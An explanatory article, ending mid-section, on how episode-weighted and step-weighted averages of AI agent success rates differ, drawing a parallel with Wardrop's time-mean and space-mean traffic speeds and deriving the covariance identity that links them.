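# Episode-weighted and step-weighted success rates in agent evaluations, and the parallel with time-mean and space-mean speed

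## Episodes, steps and the two ways to average them

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking through a website, editing a codebase or moving a robot arm. Researchers test agents by having them attempt many tasks and averaging the results. The average can count every attempt once or every action once. The two methods often give different percentages for the same records, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which method produced it. Traffic engineers have known since 1952 about a closely related problem, in which a single stream of cars has two different average speeds.

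Suppose an agent attempts three tasks. The first takes 2 actions, both correct. The second takes 4, of which 3 are correct, and the third takes 14, of which 7 are correct.

| Episode | Steps | Correct steps | Share correct | Weight if every episode counts once | Weight if every step counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 100% | 33% | 10% |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 75% | 33% | 20% |
| Long | 14 | 7 | 50% | 33% | 70% |

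Each complete attempt at one task is an *episode*, and each action within it is a *step*. An episode's length, n, is its number of steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial" and its full record a "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory"; other authors write "rollout" or "run". *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) ends a trajectory when the agent has fulfilled its instruction or hit a step limit. The limit matters because an agent that cannot solve a task may keep trying until its steps run out.

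The definition of a step varies between systems. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes a family of web-browsing agents from Microsoft, lists the 16 steps of a run that checked a hotel's availability on certain dates. Four of them are clicks at the same spot to move a calendar forward. An agent with a single command for entering a date would have needed only one step for this. *RoboAware* (2026), on a system that chooses between two ways of controlling a robot, distinguishes the control steps that drive the arm from the system's decisions. An episode can last 100 decisions, and a single software call can use 100 control steps. When every step counts once, the weight of a long episode therefore depends partly on what counts as a step.

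### The two means

The *step success rate* is the share of steps that a grader judges correct. In the three episodes it is 100%, 75% and 50%. The *episode-weighted mean* is the plain average of these rates, (1 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3 = 75%, and it counts every episode equally. The *step-weighted mean* is the share of correct steps across all three episodes combined, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. It counts every step equally, so each episode counts in proportion to its length.

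For N episodes, where episode i has score yᵢ and length nᵢ, the definitions are:

episode-weighted mean = Σyᵢ / N

step-weighted mean = Σnᵢyᵢ / Σnᵢ

The *weighting gap* is the step-weighted mean minus the episode-weighted mean, here −15 percentage points. Most of it comes from the long episode, whose poor score gets a third of the weight in the episode-weighted mean and 70% in the step-weighted mean.

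Sager and colleagues call the episode-weighted version macro averaging and the step-weighted version micro averaging, by analogy with classification, where one can average over classes or over samples. The micro average is also called the pooled average. Their macro average weights each step by the inverse of its trajectory's length, so a correct step in the short episode above adds 1/6 to the mean and a correct step in the long one adds 1/42. Both weightings seem about equally hard to justify, since macro averaging counts a click in the short task seven times as much as a click in the long one, and micro averaging can let one long task outweigh two shorter ones combined.

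The meanings of macro and micro also depend on what is being grouped. *RoboAware* groups episodes by task. Its macro average weights every task equally, and its "episode-weighted (micro) average" is the success rate over all episodes pooled. Weighting every episode equally is therefore the micro average in that paper and the macro average in the survey, and neither usage is wrong. A reader who sees only "micro-averaged success rate" has to find out what the units were.

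When the groups are all the same size, the two means are equal. If each of the three episodes had lasted 4 steps, with 4, 3 and 2 of them correct, both means would be 75%. The same holds one level up. *RoboAware* runs each of its 100 tasks ten times, so the average over tasks equals the average over the 1,000 episodes. An unweighted average of its three benchmark suites, which contain 80, 4 and 16 tasks, would be a different number. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control models, notes that the two averages differ when tasks have unequal numbers of episodes, and calls them "different estimands". An estimand is the quantity that a calculation on a sample is meant to estimate. The two means estimate different quantities, so neither is a faulty version of the other, and collecting more data will not remove the difference.

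### What is scored, and how the scores are weighted

The calculations so far scored single steps. Most headline results instead use the *episode success rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the whole task. If that requires every step to be right, only the short episode succeeds, and the rate is 1/3.

"Step-level" and "step-weighted" mean different things, though people sometimes treat them as the same. A step-level score rates a single step rather than a whole task, while a step-weighted average gives equal weight to every step rather than to every episode. Either kind of score can be averaged either way, so the example yields four numbers.

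| Scored | Every episode counts once | Every step counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 75% | 60% |
| Whole tasks | 33% | 10% |

Moving down a column changes what the grader looks at, which alone can change the success rate greatly. In *MIND2WEB* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for web agents, one model got 52.0% of steps right but completed 5.2% of tasks, because a single wrong step failed the task. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) gives an example with four checkpoints, in which an agent must find a film, its director, the director's birth year and then a playlist. If the agent misses the birth year, its task success is zero even if the playlist is correct. The paper's step success rate, a micro average over all checkpoints in the dataset, still credits the agent for the checkpoints it got right.

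*Fara-1.5* offers a cleaner comparison because both of its success rates count each attempt once. Its largest model achieved 72.9% on "process success", for taking the right intermediate steps, and 40.2% on "outcome success", for leaving the task in the right final state. In one attempt, the task was to list five early-application openings for chemists in Madison, Wisconsin. The agent searched competently and returned five, but one was in the town of Verona, so it scored 0.94 on process and failed on outcome. A gap of more than 30 points between two success rates may therefore have nothing to do with weighting, and anyone looking for a weighting effect has to compare scores of the same kind on the same episodes.

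The same choice of weights can arise within a single task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduces a benchmark that divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into "evaluation steps", which are the grader's checks, not the agent's actions. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and the agent passes the only check in the first and three of the nine checks in the second. Averaging within checkpoints and then across them gives 67%, while pooling all the checks gives 40%. The paper reports both measures and notes that the pooled one gives more weight to complex checkpoints.

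The bottom right cell of the table, 10%, is the share of all steps that lie in successful episodes (2 of 20). Few would call it a success rate, but it shows how much of the agent's activity went into work that got finished. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared ways of connecting language models to tools on one software task, and measured effort in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The median failed run consumed 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run 81,510. If half of all runs failed and these medians were also the means, completed runs would account for about 31% of the input tokens. The paper argues against averaging the costs of failed and successful runs, because the result describes neither, and it reports cost and completion separately. That is sound advice about costs, but the objection doesn't apply to the share of effort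 in successful runs, which counts the two kinds of run separately.

A researcher can use both weights in the same study, as *SCOPER* (2026) does in testing how the reasoning component of a robot system observes, judges and recovers from errors. For progress on a task, it takes the fraction of conditions satisfied within each episode and averages over episodes, so that tasks with many conditions gain no extra weight. For the questions that the system has to answer along the way, it divides correct answers by all questions asked across all episodes, and explicitly does not give each episode's accuracy equal weight. Different routes through a task lead to different sets of questions, so equal weighting would count an episode that reached one question as much as an episode that reached twenty.

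### Offline and online evaluation

In *offline evaluation*, a grader compares the agent's predicted actions with a recorded human demonstration, so the episode length is fixed before the agent starts. In *online evaluation*, the agent acts in a live or simulated environment, and its behaviour determines the episode length.

In offline evaluation, a mistake does not lengthen the episode. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes an evaluation that follows the reference trajectory step by step and, at each step, shows the model a history reconstructed from the recording, regardless of its earlier predictions. A 14-step task has 14 steps for every agent, so two agents that take the same test get the same weights. Online, an agent that gets lost may produce a 40-step episode where a better one needs 10. In a step-weighted mean,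 the weaker agent's bad episode then counts four times as much as the better agent's attempt at the same task, so the weights depend on how the agents perform.

Success also means something different online, where not every step has to be right. *UItron* (2025), which tested an agent for Chinese mobile apps both ways, notes that any failed step offline fails the task, whereas online the agent explores freely with no reference action to match. The same models consistently did better online. Sager and colleagues treat the offline task success rate as a lower bound, and cite an agent whose rate rose from 12% to 36% when human evaluators judged it on live websites. The difference can greatly affect the step-weighted numbers. If the agent in the example recovered from its seven mistakes and finished the long task, the episode success rate would rise from 33% to 67%, and the share of steps in successful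 episodes from 10% to 80%.

A better offline score does not guarantee a better agent. *GUI-Libra* (2026) constructs a case in which the offline score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while the true probability of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5, because the agent has learned to imitate the demonstrated action at the expense of other actions that would have worked. Reweighting the steps cannot fix this, because the problem is which actions the grader counts as correct.

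### When the choice matters

The two means can be equal even when episodes differ in length. If the agent had got exactly half the steps right in every episode, both would be 50%. The step-weighted mean can also be the higher of the two. If the short episode had 1 correct step, the medium one 3 and the long one all 14, the episode-weighted mean would still be 75%, but the step-weighted mean would rise to 90%.

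Run length and failure are related in real agents. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), however, found the opposite pattern when it compared runs on the same task.

How much the difference between the two means matters depends on how the results will be used. Suppose a second agent, tested offline on the same three tasks, gets 1 of 2, 2 of 4 and 12 of 14 steps right. Its episode-weighted mean is 62%, compared with the first agent's 75%, but its step-weighted mean is 75%, compared with the first agent's 60%. A buyer who saw only the episode-weighted means would pick the first agent, while one who saw only the step-weighted means would pick the second. This example is made up to produce that reversal. It doesn't show when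 and how often the two means differ in real evaluations, by how much, or whether the difference is large enough to change a ranking or a decision.

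## Time-mean and space-mean speed in traffic

An exact formula gives the difference between time-mean and space-mean speed, and engineers have measured that difference on many roads. John Glen Wardrop derived the formula in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952). The two averages differ because a slow vehicle stays on a stretch of road longer than a fast one, much as a long episode contributes more steps than a short one. An aerial photograph of the road therefore shows a larger share of slow vehicles than an observer at the roadside sees going past.

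### Two distributions of speed

Wardrop started with a stream of vehicles that all travel at the same speed, v. The *flow*, q, is the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour. The *concentration*, k, which most engineers now call density, is the number of vehicles on a mile of road at one instant. Suppose the flow is 600 vehicles an hour and the speed is 30 mph. The vehicles pass six seconds apart on average, and in six seconds each one covers a twentieth of a mile. That is the average spacing, so a mile of road holds 20 vehicles. In general the spacing is v/q, and the concentration is its inverse:

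k = q/v

At 60 mph, the same flow would put only 10 vehicles on each mile.

Real traffic has many speeds, and Wardrop treated it as a set of such streams sharing a road. Stream i has flow qᵢ, speed vᵢ and concentration kᵢ = qᵢ/vᵢ, and the totals are Q and K. Among the vehicles that pass a point, stream i has the share qᵢ/Q, and these shares make up the time-distribution of speed. Among the vehicles on the road at one instant it has the share kᵢ/K, which gives the space-distribution. Each distribution has its own mean:

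time-mean speed: Vₜ = Σqᵢvᵢ / Q

space-mean speed: Vₛ = Σkᵢvᵢ / K

Putting the two streams above on the same road gives this:

| Stream | Speed (mph) | Flow (vehicles an hour) | Concentration (vehicles a mile) | Share passing a point | Share on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30 | 600 | 20 | 50% | 67% |
| Fast | 60 | 600 | 10 | 50% | 33% |

The time-mean speed is 45 mph. The space-mean speed is (20 × 30 + 10 × 60)/30 = 40 mph.

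Wardrop described four ways of measuring speed on a road. A radar speed meter at the roadside measures the speed of each passing vehicle, and averaging these speeds gives the time mean. Two aerial photographs, taken a short interval apart, show how far each vehicle has moved, and averaging the resulting speeds gives the space mean. In the other two methods, an observer times vehicles over a short measured distance, and the same timings can give either mean. Converting each time to a speed and averaging the speeds gives the time mean. Dividing the distance by the average time gives the space mean.

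The measured share of each vehicle type also depends on whether vehicles are counted as they pass a point or along a stretch of road at one moment. TU Delft's *Microscopic and macroscopic traffic flow variables*, a chapter of course notes, gives the example of a road where trucks travel at 80 km/h and cars at 120 km/h, and 10% of the vehicles passing a detector are trucks. Trucks then make up 14.3% of the vehicles on the road. Drivers who complain that one vehicle in seven is a truck and a road authority that reports one in ten can both be right.

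### The variance formula

Two substitutions lead to Wardrop's result. Because kᵢvᵢ = qᵢ, the sum in the definition of the space mean is just the total flow, and so

Vₛ = Q/K

In the definition of the time mean, replacing qᵢ with kᵢvᵢ gives

Vₜ = Σkᵢvᵢ² / Q

Now divide the top and bottom by K. The bottom becomes Q/K, which is Vₛ. The top becomes the average squared speed of the vehicles on the road. An average of squares always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the top is Vₛ² + σₛ², where σₛ² is the variance of the space-distribution. Therefore

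Vₜ = (Vₛ² + σₛ²)/Vₛ = Vₛ + σₛ²/Vₛ

In the example, two-thirds of the vehicles on the road travel 10 mph below the space mean and one-third travel 20 mph above it. The variance is therefore (2/3) × 100 + (1/3) × 400 = 200. Dividing this by the space mean of 40 gives 5, which is the difference between the time mean of 45 and the space mean.

A variance can't be negative, so the time mean is never the lower of the two, and they are equal only when every vehicle has the same speed. Dividing the formula by Vₛ gives the gap in relative terms:

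Vₜ/Vₛ = 1 + c²

Here c is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the space-distribution divided by its mean. The time mean is 1% higher than the space mean when c is 0.1, and 25% higher when c is 0.5.

The relation Vₛ = Q/K also shows how to get the space mean from speeds recorded at a point. Since K = Σqᵢ/vᵢ, treating each of n passing vehicles as a stream of its own gives

Vₛ = n / Σ(1/vᵢ)

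The space-mean speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds recorded at a fixed point. For one vehicle at 30 mph and one at 60 mph, it is 2/(1/30 + 1/60) = 40 mph. Speeds taken from aerial photographs can be converted to the time mean with Σv²/Σv. A photograph of the same road would show two vehicles at 30 mph for every one at 60 mph, so the time mean is (30² + 30² + 60²)/(30 + 30 + 60) = 45 mph. Anyone who has the individual speeds and knows how they were collected can calculate both means.

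Wardrop illustrated the formula with eastbound traffic on Western Avenue in Greenford, west of London, where the flow was 450 vehicles an hour. The time-mean speed was 33.5 mph and the space-mean speed was 30.1 mph, with a standard deviation of 10.1 mph in the space distribution. The formula gives the same time mean, 30.1 + 10.1²/30.1 = 33.5 mph, which is about 11% above the space mean. Wardrop wrote that the coefficient of variation usually lies between 0.25 and 0.35, which puts the time mean 6 to 12% above the space mean.

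A few very slow vehicles had a large effect on the Greenford result. Of the 450 vehicles an hour, 5 travelled at 9 mph or less. These made up about 1% of the traffic passing the point but about 5% of the vehicles on the road, and they contributed more than a quarter of the variance, as calculated from the midpoints of Wardrop's speed groups. Hall, in *Traffic Stream Characteristics*, concludes from the range of speeds that the road must have had traffic signals. The Greenford result is therefore a poor guide to traffic on a motorway.

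Hall also objects to the derivation. Wardrop assumed that the vehicles in each stream are randomly spaced, so q/v is the stream's average concentration, but the number of vehicles on any given mile will vary. The relation therefore holds for averages under steady conditions, and separate measurements of flow, concentration and speed need not satisfy it exactly. The objection is strongest for stop-and-go traffic, where vehicles don't keep a constant speed.

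### Which mean to use

Only the space mean satisfies

flow = concentration × speed

On the example road, 30 vehicles a mile at the space-mean speed of 40 mph give the correct flow of 1,200 an hour. Using the time mean of 45 mph would give 1,350. Engineers more often make this error when they estimate concentration, which is harder to count than flow, by dividing flow by speed. With the time mean, they would get 26.7 vehicles a mile instead of 30. *Constructing the fundamental diagrams of traffic flow from large-scale vehicle trajectory data* (2025) avoids the problem by defining speed as flow divided by concentration. That definition gives the arithmetic mean for vehicles on a road at one instant and the harmonic mean for vehicles passing a point.

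Some researchers still use the time mean for this calculation. *Temporal-Spatial Feature Extraction Based on Convolutional Neural Networks for Travel Time Prediction* (2021) divides a flow of 1,164 cars an hour by a time-mean speed of 88 km/h and gets 13 cars per kilometre. This makes no difference to the rounded result here, because the paper's space-mean speed of 87 km/h also gives 13.

The space mean also corresponds to the average journey time. Suppose the example road is 60 miles long. The slow vehicles take two hours and the fast ones take one, so the average journey lasts 90 minutes, and 60 miles in 90 minutes is 40 mph. Dividing 60 miles by the time mean would give 80 minutes instead. Wardrop saw the choice between the means as a choice between averaging speeds and averaging journey times. He preferred times because travellers want to know how long a trip will take, delays cost money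 in proportion to their length, and times, unlike speeds, can be added across successive sections of a route.

Wardrop did see one advantage in averaging speeds. Journey times in central London had a long tail of very slow trips, while the corresponding speeds were more evenly spread, so averaging speeds took only about 60% as many runs to reach the same proportional accuracy. He advised using speeds for statistical tests if necessary, but always using journey times to work out what a change to the road had gained or lost.

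For a survey covering several routes and periods, he calculated the space mean as total vehicle-miles divided by total vehicle-hours. Even this average can mislead when journey distances change. After Slough introduced a one-way system, the mean speed rose by 10%, but routes became 21% longer and the average journey took 10% more time. A similar scheme at Holland Road in London raised speeds by 20% and distances by 10%, and journeys took 10% less time.

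Wardrop thought that the choice of mean might not matter much in a particular investigation, but that it was "most important" to use the same one throughout. He was worried about comparisons between surveys made years apart or by different people. If one team photographed the example road from the air and another later measured speeds with a radar meter, they would report 40 mph and then 45, an apparent increase of 12.5% even though the traffic had not changed.

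### Estimating the space mean from loop detectors

Most traffic control centres depend on loop detectors, coils of wire under the road surface that sense the metal of passing vehicles. A pair of loops can measure each vehicle's speed. However, *A simple algorithm for the estimation of road traffic space mean speeds* (Martínez-Díaz and Pérez, 2015) explains that the software usually stores only the arithmetic mean for each period, which may last from 20 seconds to 15 minutes. This is the time mean, and the control centre can't calculate the harmonic mean without the individual speeds. Wardrop's formula doesn't help, because it requires the space mean and its variance, and the control centre has neither.

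Martínez-Díaz and Pérez use a formula that works in the opposite direction, which they credit to work by Rakha in 2005:

Vₛ = Vₜ − σₜ²/Vₜ

Here σₜ² is the variance of the speeds recorded at the point. *Freeway Travel Time Estimation Based on Spot Speed Measurements*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, also estimates the space mean from this variance and reports errors of 0 to 1%. The formula is exact for the two-stream example, where the variance is 225 and 45 − 225/45 = 40. In general it is an approximation, and very slow vehicles make it less accurate. On Western Avenue, where the standard deviation at the point was 9.1 mph, it gives 31.0 mph, which is 3% above the true space mean of 30.1 mph. This removes about three-quarters of the gap between the time mean and the space mean.

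The variance is usually missing from the stored data too. Martínez-Díaz and Pérez describe a way to estimate it that Soriguera and Robusté found in 2011. Many European detectors also count the vehicles travelling below a reference speed, such as 100 km/h. If speeds follow a normal distribution, that count and the mean are enough to determine the standard deviation. Suppose the time mean is 106 km/h and 30% of vehicles travel below 100 km/h. In a normal distribution, 30% of values lie more than 0.52 standard deviations below the mean, so the 6 km/h gap between 100 and the mean is 0.52 standard deviations, and the standard deviation is about 11.4 km/h. The reverse formula then gives a space mean of 104.8 km/h.

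Martínez-Díaz and Pérez replaced the normal distribution with a log-normal one, which rules out negative speeds and allows for a longer tail of high ones. They tested the change on two days of data from the AP-9 motorway in north-west Spain, which included individual speeds to check the estimates against. For 4,662 vehicles in the right-hand lane, using the time mean in place of the space mean caused an average error of 1.35%. Soriguera and Robusté's method reduced it to 1.05% and the log-normal version to 0.79%. Over 11 combinations of lane, vehicle type and settings, the log-normal version improved on the time mean in eight, did worse in two and produced no usable estimate in one.

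The gains are small because the original errors were small, between 0.27% and 2.04%. Both methods also assume that traffic stays steady within each period. That assumption fails when a queue forms or clears, so the methods are least reliable when a correction would be most useful.

Speeds reported by vehicles bring a different weighting problem. The mapping company HERE warns in *Average-mean speed* that its figure averages all the speed observations on a road segment, so a vehicle has more influence if it stays there longer or reports more often. If every vehicle reported once a second, the average would be close to the space mean. On one mile of the example road, a slow vehicle would send 120 reports and a fast one 60, and the average of the 180 speeds would be 40 mph. If some devices report more often than others, the average may not match either of Wardrop's means.

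### How large the gap is on real roads

In free-flowing motorway traffic, time-mean and space-mean speed usually differ by about 1% or less. Hall cites measurements of 184 vehicles on Interstate 94 in Minnesota, whose arithmetic mean speed was 39.862 km/h and harmonic mean 39.769 km/h. The observers had recorded speeds only to the nearest mile per hour, so the difference was well below the precision of the data.

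In *Characteristics of Speed Dispersion and Its Relationships with the Fundamental Traffic Flow*, Chung and Recker (2010) analysed 233,026 vehicles in light and heavy traffic on Interstate 80 near Berkeley, California, in five-minute periods. They calculated the coefficient of variation from the two means using Wardrop's formula, so squaring it gives the gap between the means as a fraction of the space mean. In free flow the coefficient was typically between 7 and 11%, so the gap was 0.5 to 1.2%. When a general-traffic lane slowed to below 10 mph, the coefficient was 37 to 39% and the gap about 14 to 15%. In the slowest period for all five lanes together, the space mean was 10.1 mph and the coefficient 72%, so the time mean must have been about 15.3 mph, or 52% higher.

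Hall had concluded that the difference was of little practical importance on motorways, even in congestion. He relied on a Chicago freeway study that fitted a straight line to the two means. At a time mean of 32.2 km/h, close to the lowest speed observed, the line gives a space mean of 30.0 km/h, a gap of about 7%. Hall noted that the true relation is curved and that the line may misrepresent the size of the difference, especially at low speeds. The California data include much slower traffic.

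The gap between time-mean and space-mean speed also depends on which vehicles are averaged together. At a space-mean speed of 20 mph, Chung and Recker's fitted curves imply a gap of 5 to 6% within each of the three outer lanes, but about 15% when all lanes are pooled. Differences in speed between lanes add to the variance even if traffic within each lane is fairly uniform.

The largest published gaps between the two mean speeds come from the Amsterdam ring road. Knoop, Hoogendoorn and van Zuylen (2009), in *Empirical Differences Between Time Mean Speed and Space Mean Speed*, used nearly four weeks of individual vehicle records from a three-lane stretch with a 100 km/h speed limit. They pooled the lanes and compared the arithmetic and harmonic means of the speeds over periods from 10 seconds to 15 minutes. The two means differed most at low speeds. With 10-second periods, the density calculated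 from the harmonic mean was sometimes four times that calculated from the arithmetic mean.

A factor of four is extreme, but three vehicles are enough to produce it in so short a period. If they pass at 80, 80 and 5 km/h, their arithmetic mean speed is 55 km/h and their harmonic mean is 13.3 km/h. Knoop and colleagues suggest that pooling the lanes and larger speed differences between trucks and cars partly explain why their gaps exceeded those in American data. Chung and Recker cite earlier work that found gaps of 10 to 30% in congestion, which is probably a better guide to ordinary heavy traffic.

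Errors of this size affect the models that engineers build from the data. Knoop and colleagues fitted curves relating flow to density, and the space mean gave a closer fit for every length of period. It also better matched the speed at which traffic jams spread backwards along the road, about 20 km/h. The evidence on jam density, the number of vehicles per kilometre when traffic has stopped, is weaker. Knoop and colleagues conclude that the time mean usually leads to underestimates and that the space mean gives more consistent values, but the claim of consistency holds only without the outliers, which they discarded. Their space-mean estimates ranged from 107 to 525 vehicles per kilometre of lane, and 525 would leave less than two metres for each vehicle.

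Their space means were also harmonic means of speeds at a detector, which equal the true space mean only when traffic is steady. They tried to limit the problem by removing periods close to a change between free flow and congestion. But vehicles in a jam still stop and start between detectors, and measuring how far the harmonic mean was from the average speed of the vehicles on the road would require records of their full paths.

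## Why the two averages differ: length and success vary together

In traffic, the gap between the two mean speeds depends on a variance. For agents, the gap between the two averages depends on the covariance between episode length and score, which measures whether they tend to rise and fall together. The step-weighted mean is lower than the episode-weighted mean when longer episodes tend to score lower, which makes the covariance negative, and higher when longer episodes tend to score higher.

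### The covariance identity

Let n be the length of an episode and x its score, and let "mean" stand for an average that counts every episode once. Dividing the top and bottom of Σnx/Σn by the number of episodes shows that the step-weighted mean equals mean(nx)/mean(n). The definition of covariance is

Cov(n, x) = mean(nx) − mean(n) × mean(x)

Solving this for mean(nx) and dividing by mean(n) gives

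step-weighted mean = mean(x) + Cov(n, x) / mean(n)

Here mean(x) is the episode-weighted mean, so

weighting gap = Cov(n, x) / mean(n)

In the three-episode example, the lengths are 2, 4 and 14 and the scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The products nx of length and score are 2, 3 and 7, and their mean is 4. The mean length is 6.67 and the mean score is 0.75, so their product is 5. The covariance is therefore 4 − 5 = −1, and the gap is −1/6.67 = −0.15, or −15 percentage points.

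The identity requires a covariance calculated by dividing by N. It is then exact for any number of episodes, however their lengths and scores are distributed. Many statistical programs divide by N − 1 instead, which here would give a covariance of −1.5 and an incorrect gap of −22.5 points.

The same result appears in largely unrelated fields. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a paper on training language models to use tools, proves it with tokens in place of steps. *Learning 3D biophysical cell properties from 2D images and cell-population statistics* (2026) states it for any non-negative weights. In its example, four cells have volumes of 70, 80, 100 and 110 femtolitres, and counting the largest four times raises the mean from 90 to 98.6.

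*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) derives the identity for AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. It points out that the micro and macro averages are equal exactly when the covariance is zero, and that equal group sizes are sufficient for this but not necessary. Length and score can still be related when their covariance is zero. If episodes of 2, 4 and 6 steps score 50%, 100% and 50%, both means are 67%, although the agent does best on the 4-step episode.

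The step-weighted mean can also change when the agent's accuracy doesn't. If the long episode had lasted 34 steps, with half of them still correct, the episode-weighted mean would stay at 75%, but the step-weighted mean would fall from 60% to 55%. *StreamProfileBench* (2026), which tests how well models infer users' profiles from streams of data, proves more generally that when users' sequences differ in length, the expected value of its pooled average depends on those lengths, but the expected value of its macro average doesn't. The proof doesn't account for any correlation between one step and the next.

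The best-known use of the identity is in evolutionary biology, where Price (1970) used it to describe natural selection. The weight is a parent's number of offspring, the score is the frequency of a gene in that parent, and the gap between the two averages is the change in the gene's frequency from one generation to the next. An episode corresponds to a parent, and its steps correspond to offspring that all inherit the parent's score. According to Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, two other geneticists had found the covariance equation independently, in 1966 and 1967.

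Price noted that the equation also works outside genetics. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, the covariance gives the difference in mean IQ between those who start and those who finish. He thought recognising the covariance helped greatly in reasoning but not in calculating numbers. The same seems true for agents, since anyone with the full records can calculate both means directly, and the covariance is useful mainly for explaining or predicting the difference between them.

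### How large the gap can be

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the identity can also take this form:

weighting gap = correlation of n and x × coefficient of variation of n × standard deviation of x

In the example, the correlation between length and score is −0.933, the coefficient of variation of length (standard deviation divided by mean) is 0.787, and the standard deviation of scores is 0.204. Their product is the gap, −0.15. The gap is zero when length and score are uncorrelated, when all episodes have the same length, or when they all have the same score.

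A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so the gap in either direction can't exceed the product of the other two factors. In the example that limit is 16.1 points, and the actual gap is close to it only because length and success are almost perfectly correlated. Scores between 0 and 1 with mean m have a standard deviation of at most √(m(1 − m)), which never exceeds 0.5, so the gap is at most half the coefficient of variation of length. If the standard deviation of length is half the mean, the gap can't exceed 25 points. With the same lengths, a correlation of −0.3 and a 50% success rate, the gap would be −7.5 points.

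In 2018, Xiao-Li Meng published a formula with the same three factors, which survey statisticians use. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies it to polling for the 2024 US presidential election. The error in a sample mean is the product of the correlation between responding and the answer ("data quality"); √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of the population that responds ("data quantity"); and the standard deviation of the answers ("problem difficulty"). The second factor is also a coefficient of variation, for a weight that equals 1 for people who respond and 0 for everyone else.

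*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) gives a version of this formula for surveys that weight their respondents. If everyone responds and the weights are episode lengths, the middle factor becomes the coefficient of variation of length, and the formula gives the gap between the step-weighted and episode-weighted success rates. None of the factors is the number of episodes, so running more episodes doesn't remove the gap. In a survey, though, the difference is an error, because the population mean is the correct answer.

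### Pass or fail outcomes

When each episode either succeeds or fails, the step-weighted rate depends only on the episode success rate, q, and the length ratio, Δ, which is the mean length of failed episodes divided by the mean length of successful ones.

Take the mean length of a successful episode as the unit of length. For each episode in the data, successes then contribute q units of steps on average and failures contribute (1 − q)Δ. The share of steps that lie in successful episodes is

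step-weighted success rate = q / (q + (1 − q)Δ)

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* derives this formula and, by subtraction, the gap:

weighting gap = −q(1 − q)(Δ − 1) / (q + (1 − q)Δ)

In the three-episode example, only the 2-step episode succeeds, so q is 1/3. The failures average 9 steps, so Δ is 9/2 = 4.5. With these values, the formula gives the same 10% we found earlier by counting steps.

| Episode success rate | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1.25 | Δ = 1.5 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
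|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| 25% | 40% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 8% |
| 50% | 67% | 44% | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| 75% | 86% | 71% | 67% | 60% | 43% |
| 90% | 95% | 88% | 86% | 82% | 69% |

The calculation is easier with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Weighting by steps divides the odds of success by Δ. An agent that succeeds half the time has odds of 1 to 1. If its failures last twice as long as its successes, Δ is 2 and the step-weighted odds are 1 to 2, a success rate of 33%.

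For a given length ratio Δ above 1, the step-weighted rate falls furthest below the episode success rate q when q = √Δ/(1 + √Δ), and the gap is then (√Δ − 1)/(√Δ + 1). When Δ = 2, the largest gap is 17 percentage points, from 58.6% to 41.4%. When Δ = 1.25, the gap is at most 5.6 points at any success rate. The coding agents mentioned earlier had failed runs that were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones. If those figures compare mean lengths, the largest possible gaps for these agents range from about 3 to 15 points.

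The two averages differ only when successful and failed episodes have different mean lengths. Even large variation in length among individual episodes doesn't produce a gap by itself.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* also reports measurements that can test the formula. During the last 300 of 500 batches in one training run, a model that could run Python code solved 25.2% of its mathematics problems, but successful attempts accounted for only 19.8% of its turns. Successful attempts averaged 2.16 turns and failed ones 3.03, a length ratio of 1.40. With these averages, the formula gives 19.4% of turns. The difference probably arises because the paper averages rates calculated separately for each batch.

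A length ratio above 1 doesn't show that the agent keeps going longer when it is failing. Hard tasks may simply need more steps. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task four times each:

| Task | Steps in successful attempts | Steps in failed attempts | Mean length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6, 6, 6 | 2 | 5 | 75% |
| Hard | 22 | 18, 18, 18 | 19 | 25% |

Failed attempts are shorter than successful ones on each task, but they are longer in the pooled results, with a mean of 14 steps against 10, because most of the failures come from the hard task. The step-weighted success rate is therefore 40/96, or 42%, which is lower than the episode success rate of 50%.

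Biologists face the same problem when they separate selection among groups from selection within them. Frank explains that Price's equation can be expanded for this purpose into the covariance between group averages plus the average covariance within groups. For the two tasks, the covariance between mean length and success rate is −1.75, and the covariance within each task is +0.75. Dividing by the overall mean length of 12 splits the gap of −8.3 points into −14.6 points from differences between tasks and +6.3 points from differences between attempts at the same task. Opposite effects like these could explain why one study of coding agents found that failed runs were longer overall, while another found that they were shorter when it compared runs on the same task.

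### How far the traffic parallel holds

In the traffic analogy, an episode corresponds to a vehicle, its score to the vehicle's speed, and its length to the time the vehicle spends on the road. Counting each episode once is like counting each vehicle as it passes a point. Choosing a step at random is like choosing a vehicle from an aerial photograph, because a vehicle that spends twice as long on the road is twice as likely to be in the picture.

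| Traffic | Agents |
|---|---|
| Vehicle passing a point | Episode counted once |
| Time spent on the road | Episode length |
| Vehicle in a photograph | Step chosen at random |
| Speed | Score |
| Time-mean speed | Episode-weighted mean |
| Space-mean speed | Step-weighted mean |

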